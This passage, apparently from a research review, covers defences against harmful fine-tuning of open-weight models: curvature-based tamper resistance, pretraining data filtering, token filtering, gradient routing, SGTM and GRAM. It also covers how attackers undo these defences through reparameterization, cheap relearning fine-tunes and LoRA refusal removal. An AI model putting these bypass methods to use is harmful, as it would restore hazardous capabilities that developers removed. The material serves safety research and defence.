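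Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object to relying on curvature alone. Earlier work in this area used the ratio κ between the largest and smallest curvature, and a bound on the distance left after t updates:

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

where θ* is the best set of weights for the attacker. A large κ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly, but the actual distance can shrink much faster. In the two-weight loss above, κ is 10,000, yet an attacker who only needs to change a finishes in one update.

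Nguyen and colleagues therefore also train the model to have small gradients on harmful data, and report that this resists harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving usefulness. Their theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which real language models don't have. It also assumes that the gradients stay small throughout the attack, but the training makes them small only near the released weights, and the two-weight network also had a small gradient at the start.

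### What the limit theorem covers

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can reverse SpecDef's effect. They first prove that, for networks with bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged. The attacker can undo this change by spreading each enlarged matrix over several matrices with smaller singular values. If the network has n matrices and the largest singular value is M, this reduces the largest singular value to M^(1/k) with at most (k − 1)n extra layers.

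The defender gains little by raising M. If M is a million, the attacker can reduce it to 100 with k = 3 and at most 2n extra layers. If M is a trillion, reaching 100 takes k = 6 and at most 5n extra layers. In tests on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer altered, undoing factors of 100,000 to 10 million multiplied the number of parameters by roughly four to ten. At the largest factor, each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation might deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group.

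The theorem covers changes that a developer makes once, before release, and that slow training by raising the largest curvature while keeping the model's outputs essentially the same. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude more broadly that any method that works by making harmful training take longer is vulnerable. That conclusion also depends on their argument against the other two ways of slowing an attacker, which is plausible but not part of the theorem. TAR, RepNoise and SEAM change the model's outputs and need not raise its curvature, so the evidence against them comes from experiments.

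The theorem does not apply to removing the knowledge itself, or to defences that do not depend on the speed of training. For the latter, the researchers suggest encryption that limits what someone can compute with the weights, and hardware that checks what software is running. The theorem shows that the extra layers are enough to undo the defence, but it does not give the minimum effort an attack requires, so an easier method may exist.

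### Resistance without removal

A model can be hard to retrain and still have the harmful capability. Kuo and colleagues found that methods involving no training could get harmful answers from models defended with TAR and SEAM, so the defences had left much of the harmful knowledge in place. SpecDef is an even clearer case because it doesn't change the model's outputs, so a model that could answer hazardous questions before SpecDef was applied can still answer them afterwards.

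In one experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained a very small language model on a task and then scrubbed the task from it. The scrubbed model took 252 updates on average to relearn the task, while a model never trained on it took 75 to learn it. The researchers then rescaled one scrubbed copy without changing its outputs or internal representations, and its relearning time fell from 280 updates to 25.

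## Leaving hazardous data out of pretraining

Developers use data filtering to try to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge, so that they don't have to remove it later. They search the pretraining data for text on a dangerous subject, delete it, and train the model on the rest. If the filter missed nothing, the result would be like Blank, the model in the inspector's test that had never been trained on the subject, and an attacker would have to teach it from the beginning. Real filters miss some hazardous text and delete some useful text. Even after perfect filtering, teaching the model the subject may take little training.

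### Building a filter

Filtering usually takes five steps:

1. Define the domain, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, and decide which neighbouring subjects the model should keep.
2. Collect examples from inside and outside the domain, and train a classifier on them. This is a small model that scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to the domain.
3. Choose a threshold score.
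4. Delete everything that scores above it, either as whole documents or as single tokens.
5. Pretrain on the remaining text, usually with extra text to make up for what is gone.

The threshold decides which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones.

| Threshold | Hazardous documents deleted | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents deleted |
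|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 20 | 49,950 |
| High | 800 | 200 | 4,995 |

The low threshold catches 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 2% of the documents it deletes are hazardous (its precision). With the high threshold, recall falls to 80% and precision rises to 14%. Precision is low at both thresholds because hazardous text is rare, so even a small error rate on harmless text affects many documents. The harmless documents that a biology filter deletes are mostly about biology, so the loss is concentrated in that subject, even though losing 5% of a web collection may not matter much overall.

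### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, targeting the biology covered by WMDP. Several companies had reported filtering their pretraining data for safety, but none had given precise details of what they removed or what effect it had. The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of following instructions.

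Their filter had two stages. To build a blocklist, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to such papers. Any document with two or more of these terms went on to a classifier, which they had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. The researchers used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. They kept a flagged document only if every part of it scored below 0.0105. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

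A model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test that scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options. Guessing would give about 25% on either test.

| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
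|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The blocklist deleted 8.4% of the web documents with little effect on general scores. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that trained the models, concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. But the unfiltered model was weak for its size and knew only a modest amount of hazardous biology, so it had little to lose. The general tests also contain few questions close to the deleted material, so a virologist might notice a gap that doesn't show up in an average over 57 school and university subjects.

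### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP collection of hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking soon regained its original score. The filtered models learned much more slowly, and according to EleutherAI they were still noticeably behind the unfiltered model when fine-tuning ended.

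Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gave clearer evidence about what the weights contained. The articles were unrelated to hazardous biology, but training on them was enough to undo circuit breaking. Harmless data had also restored suppressed knowledge in the unlearning experiments. The filtered models' scores did not change, because these models had no suppressed knowledge to restore.

The slow relearning is harder to interpret. Rosati and colleagues used two of these models in the experiment where rescaling some weights made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one. They also prove that, if the safe and hazardous data are independent samples, perfect filtering gives

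I(D_H; Θ) = 0

where D_H is the hazardous data and Θ the trained weights. The weights then reveal nothing about the particular hazardous documents that the developer left out. But the proof sets no limit on how fast the model could learn the subject, because the permitted data may have built features that make it easy. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured therefore belongs to those models and those attacks, and other filtered models may have more or less of it.

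All the models improved with fine-tuning, so Casper overstated the result when the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study. He said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI's post says that the researchers did not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data, and the paper points out that someone who can run 100 updates can almost certainly run thousands more. The researchers put more hope in the data being hard to get, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000.

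The researchers also tried to strengthen the defence by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixing these false versions into the last stage of training. This did little to slow relearning and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to work better against hazardous knowledge than against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can find, while a model can be toxic or compliant without knowing any particular fact. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous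 text that someone puts in its prompt.

### A good classifier that made a poor filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers for finding such text, using answers that a language model had written to harmless and harmful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

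Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so the researchers had the small classifier scan everything and used Claude as a second check. This combination failed, as the model pretrained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data. The small classifier alone worked better. The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the artificial ones in their test, and that labelled examples may convey what counts as harmful better than instructions do. A developer therefore cannot choose a filter by its classifier's score alone, and may have to pretrain models to find out how well the filter works.

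With the small classifier, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. At that threshold, the researchers found no significant loss on general tests, including harmless chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

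### Deleting single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a page about farming may contain one sentence on disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English pages. They tested whether deleting only the relevant tokens would work better. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

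In their collection, 77% of documents contained medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents as medical. Only about half the tokens in those flagged documents were medical. Filtering by document would therefore miss many medical passages and delete a lot of non-medical text.

Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to find about 600 medical features in an existing model's activations. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule extends the label to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

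They deleted tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The loss becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if that token is medical and 1 otherwise. With removal, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical words it reads.

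Across a range of thresholds, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same effect on medicine. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no clear loss in other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

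Rathi and Radford also measured how much filtering slowed the learning of medical text in models of different sizes. They calculated the slowdown by dividing the computation used to train a filtered model by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown grew with model size, reaching about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

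The figure of 7,000 depends on extending the trend beyond the models that the researchers trained, so it is less well supported than the trend's direction. In these experiments, the amount of text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation would therefore have about 1.8 billion/√7,000, or 22 million, parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million.

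Some researchers have worried that a model needs to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the non-medical ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusing in this test only requires telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The models trained with token filtering were worse at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily make them refuse on some filtered subjects and not others.

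The filter also has to start early in pretraining. Starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

Finally, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For the largest model, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. Masking required three times as many as RMU, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document, but found a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. The two studies used different subjects, defences and measures, so the advantage of filtering over later defences probably varies.

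### Viral proteins

The most detailed study of how much effort it takes to undo filtering concerns models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids and can be written as a string of letters. ESM-2 is a family of models that learn to fill in missing letters, and biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral data out of training as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect plants, animals or other complex organisms. Scale AI and its research partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to tell how much capability filtering had removed or how much of it fine-tuning could restore.

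*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) compared models pretrained on all the data with models pretrained on filtered versions. The researchers trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each, and made the comparison at every size. They did not need a classifier to filter the data, because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). Another removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the broadest also removed closely related proteins from other organisms (4.8% in total).

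The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the models. The middle column gives the rise in loss when the models filled in viral proteins. The last column gives the change in correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
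| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means the model typically gives the right amino acid about 16% less probability. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The changes in correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. Like Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering reduces the targeted capability more in larger models. This is because unfiltered models improve faster on viral proteins as they grow than filtered models do.

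Among virus families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in the 3-billion-parameter model's loss. The unfiltered model had predicted retroviruses best, which left the most room for filtering to raise the loss. Broader filters raised the loss more, but not in proportion to the number of sequences they removed. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and raised the loss on viral proteins 1.6 times as much.

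Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered their average performance in both filling in viral proteins and predicting mutations. The most expensive case, filling in viral proteins with the 3-billion-parameter model, took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). This takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning.

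Recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. Otherwise the recovered model seemed equivalent to the unfiltered one. When the researchers trained both on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two models' final scores on viral proteins differed by only 0.001.

The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for some differences between model sizes. Their tests measure general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They tried only ordinary fine-tuning, so more efficient attacks may exist. But the gap that fine-tuning had to close was still growing when they stopped pretraining, so longer pretraining would probably have widened it.

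### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four fine-tuning runs. One run that updates every weight would then take about 10 chip-hours, or $50. A standard rule gives a similar answer. It estimates training computation as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

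6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

The estimated price of the run is therefore about right, but the run did not fully undo the filter, since the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one. Doubling its length would still cost about $100, but nobody has shown that this would be enough, and the attack had already trained on its collection of papers twice. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the data, which is small for viral proteins because the sequences are public. For hazardous text, it could be far more than the cost of the computation.

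It is tempting to compare the cost of recovery with the cost of pretraining. For the largest protein model, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs

so recovery took between 14/5,700 and 24/5,700, or roughly 0.25% to 0.42%, of the original computation. This makes the filter look almost worthless. But most of the pretraining taught the model about other proteins, and the attacker gets that knowledge for free with the download. Adding more non-viral data to pretraining would make the percentage smaller even if recovery became no easier.

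It is fairer to compare the computation needed for recovery with the computation the unfiltered model used to train on viral proteins. These made up 0.878% of the sequences, so they accounted for about 50 exaFLOPs of pretraining, assuming they are about as long as other proteins. Recovery took 28% to 48% of that. The attacker therefore had to repeat a substantial part of the original training on viral proteins, as one would expect if the filter had kept the knowledge out. In the unlearning experiments, by contrast, ten harmless examples could restore most of what a model seemed to have lost.

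Shah and colleagues' ratio of the cost of restoring a capability to the cost of creating it is 1 for any perfectly filtered model, even if the subject costs little to teach. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the useful figure is therefore the total cost of teaching it the subject, including data and expertise, compared with the attacker's other options.

### Whether recovery gets harder with scale

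Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer tokens to recover, relative to the number they were pretrained on, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies set the amount of pretraining data differently. Rathi and Radford used about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model had about 30 times as much pretraining data as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens.

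The effect is large enough to reverse the trend. The table shows the number of tokens the protein models needed to recover, divided first by the 315 billion tokens they trained on and then by 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of 315 billion | Share of 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
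| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

The share rises in one column and falls in the other, although the recovery data are the same. The last column shows that the share can fall even as the number of tokens rises. It does not predict what would have happened with less pretraining, since that would also have changed how much the filtered models had to catch up. The rise in tokens is clear only up to 650 million parameters, because the ranges for the two largest protein models overlap.

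Other differences may matter too. Rathi and Radford chose the attacker's learning rate separately for each model, while Maiwald and colleagues used one rate for all sizes, which may have made recovery look harder at some sizes than at others. *DETER* (2026), which tries to suppress a subject during pretraining, tunes the rate, as Rathi and Radford did. The subjects also differ, and medical English may overlap with the rest of the training data more than viral proteins do.

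In the protein study, the absolute amount of computation needed for recovery did rise with model size, mostly because larger models need more computation to process each token. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn faster. They did learn faster, but also had more to catch up on. If about a billion tokens were still enough for a model 100 times larger than their largest, the computation would cost around $6,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the five small models they tested, and even $6,000 would stop only an attacker with very little money.

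## Confining a capability to parameters that can be deleted

With data filtering, the model still learns from any hazardous text the filter misses, and it has the same gaps for every user, including a vaccine researcher who needs the knowledge. A developer can instead train on all the text but steer what the model learns from the hazardous text into a known part of the network (localization). The developer can then delete that part before publishing the model (ablation), or keep it switched on for customers with a legitimate need.

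### Choosing which weights learn

Most of this work builds on a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training lets every weight learn from every piece of text. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

θ_new = θ_old − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x; θ_old)

Here x is the text, m(x) is a mask that lists one number for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training on x updates a weight as usual if its mask entry is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the entry is 0. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

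In practice, Cloud and colleagues apply the mask while the software is calculating the gradient. The calculation runs backwards through the network, from the loss to each unit. The signal g at a unit v is a sum over the units u that v feeds into:

g_v = Σ α_vu · g_u · (∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, the signal stops there, so the weights behind it learn nothing through that connection.

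In a two-block example, a shared block has weight a, a removable block has weight b, and the score on a hazardous question is a + b, where 1 is the full answer. Both weights start at 0. With a loss of ½(a + b − 1)², both have the same gradient, a + b − 1, so ordinary training raises each to 0.5. Deleting the removable block then leaves a score of 0.5. If the gradients are instead multiplied by a mask of 0 for a and 1 for b, a stays at 0 while b rises to 1, and deletion leaves a score of 0. If general text had already raised a to 0.3, b would rise only to 0.7. Deletion would then leave 0.3, the same score as a model never trained on the hazardous text.

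### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws the images from those numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and digits 5–9 to the other half. A new decoder trained on the half meant for 5–9 redrew those digits well, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

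For language models, the researchers add new neurons, route the forget set to them during training, delete them, and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the data. When all these stories were labelled correctly, filtering gave the best protection against relearning. After the researchers allowed for the general damage from routing, the routed model resisted fine-tuning on 64 forest stories no better than a model unlearned with RMU, a method whose effects are easy to reverse.

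Routing did better than filtering when some labels were missing. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, reports that when only half of the forest stories were labeled, routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. A commenter said leading companies would probably choose filtering because they care about performance.

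### Absorption

Both methods had the same labels, so routing must have kept some of the unlabelled forest text out of the shared weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. The two-block network shows one way it can happen. Suppose half the hazardous text is labelled. Only the removable block learns from that half, while both blocks learn from the unlabelled half. Both respond to the same error, so b rises twice as fast as a, and the error reaches zero when a is 1/3 and b is 2/3. Deleting the removable block then leaves a third of the answer. If a filter with the same labels discarded the labelled half instead, the model would still learn the full answer from the rest.

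Cloud and colleagues also suggest that labelled text builds features in the removable part that help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the shared weights to learn from. This requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled text. Consistent with that, they found no absorption in DEMix, a design with separate blocks for different subjects in which only one block per layer is active at a time. Deleting its forest block raised the loss on forest stories only when the labels were complete.

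Absorption can also extend beyond the text that the developer labels. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers in the model's activations, but that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They then routed 20 virology-related tokens (words and word fragments) in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the removable part initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with 32 updates on web text and then fine-tuned it on two hazardous documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than those words. But an increase of 0.18 is small, and the fine-tuning attack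 used only two documents.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Blocking the signal partway through the network also disturbs the gradients of weights further back that are supposed to learn. It also fails to protect some weights just after the blocked units, which can still learn from hazardous text. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) calculates the whole gradient normally, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the removable part. The method treats three kinds of text differently:

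- On text labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction but only the removable part learns.
- On text confidently labelled harmless, the removable part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- On all other text, training is ordinary.

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The removable part consisted of 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. The researchers then hid the labels on some of the Spanish. Whatever share they hid, SGTM removed more Spanish than either filtering or the original form of gradient routing, but its model was worse at English than the filtered one. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's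 final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

To measure how much had leaked into the shared weights, they compared SGTM with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

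965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067

For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The measured leakage may be too low, because deleting part of a network can make the right words extremely improbable, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other Spanish tests but not in this one.

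Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. With all masks off, they measured how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's weights. Spanish would have changed the removable part more than the shared part, and much more than English would have, as expected if absorption occurs. But Spanish would also have changed the shared part almost as much as English would have, which is hard to explain given how little Spanish the shared part seemed to learn. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but they did not test this.

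### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had labelled each article by topic. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

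The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on each kind of text. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else. The filtered models have negative figures for general subjects because they trained on extra general text in place of the deleted text.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
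| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Model | Updates to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
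| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as much fine-tuning to reverse as RMU, but RMU is easily reversed. The match with filtering is better evidence of removal. The SGTM model was slightly weaker in general, which might have slowed its relearning, so the researchers also compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a similar level of general knowledge. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

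It is less clear how much biology the model had learned before deletion. It performed only as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with 85% less computation. The removable part was small and had to learn the subject almost alone. A developer who only wants a safe model may not mind, but nobody could sell the undeleted version as an expert in biology. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the removable part and let some shared weights learn from biology too, the 85% penalty before deletion fell to 30%. After deletion the penalty was 88%, so more knowledge of biology remained than with the smaller removable part.

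### GRAM: several modules in one model

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), came out in July 2026. It adds small blocks of neurons, one for each hazardous subject, to every feed-forward layer, the kind of layer that processes each token separately. The output of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large core block, and each other Eᵢ is the module for one subject. The switch mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Each batch of training text follows one of these rules:

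| Text in the batch | Blocks in use | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Everything in use |
| Hazardous subject i | Core and module i | Module i always, the shared weights with probability p_as |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Everything |

GRAM is less strict than SGTM because p_as lets the shared weights learn from some of the hazardous text. This makes the modules more useful when they are on, but the model retains more hazardous knowledge when they are off. Tests on children's stories measured the compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model was meant to keep. It also increased the ratio on deleted topics, from 0.69 to 0.89 before fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after.

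The other setting, p_cr, prepares the core to work with or without the modules. When p_cr was 0, the model's ratio on general text was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. When p_cr was 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

The main experiment on stories used 26-million-parameter models and two million stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them. The table gives average compute ratios, including for LoRA adapters (described below) and MaxEnt, the unlearning method from the distillation experiments.

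| Method | General text | Kept topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to filtering on every measure with a single training run. The researchers gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise. The model wrote that the boy found a small alien outside when the module for alien encounters was on, and tiny robots when it was off. When the researchers increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, the model retained its general ability and the topics it was meant to keep, but the ratio on deleted topics rose slightly.

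### GRAM on hazardous subjects

Roland and colleagues next trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general text included papers on other subjects, so that learning what a scientific paper looks like would not be mistaken for a module's knowledge of its subject.

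GRAM again matched filtering in what it kept and what it removed. It also resisted relearning about as well as filtering when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the deleted subjects. MaxEnt seemed to remove knowledge of the subjects too, but fine-tuning mostly restored it.

A developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised that number, performance on the module's subject rose smoothly to about the level of the ordinary model, and performance on general text stayed the same. In sample sentences, switching a module off mainly affected specialist words, such as "viral" and "fission".

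### LoRA adapters on a filtered model

Roland and colleagues found that a simpler method did about as well when all the labels were correct. They pretrained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each hazardous subject. (LoRA is also the method that Lermen and colleagues used to remove refusals from Llama 2.) If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, an adapter adds a second term:

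output = Wx + BAx

Here A reduces x to a short list of numbers and B expands the list, so the two matrices together have far fewer weights than W. In the 800-million-parameter model, the list had about 128 numbers.

Removal is easier to demonstrate with this method. W never changes while the adapter trains, so deleting the adapter leaves exactly the filtered model. With GRAM, researchers have to run experiments to find out how much of the capability reached the shared weights. The adapters add nothing to filtering if a developer only wants to publish a restricted model, but they let a developer give some customers access to the missing subject without pretraining another model.

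When Roland and colleagues switched on all four GRAM modules at once, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together generally made the model worse. Four GRAM modules therefore give 16 usable combinations. Filtering would need a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better. The shape of the added parts doesn't seem to explain the differences between the methods, because GRAM built from LoRA adapters behaved much like ordinary GRAM, and small blocks trained on a frozen filtered model behaved much like LoRA adapters. But those tests did not cover combining several parts. They also warn that their setup favoured LoRA, since an adapter may be too small to learn from much larger amounts of text.

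### Half the labels missing

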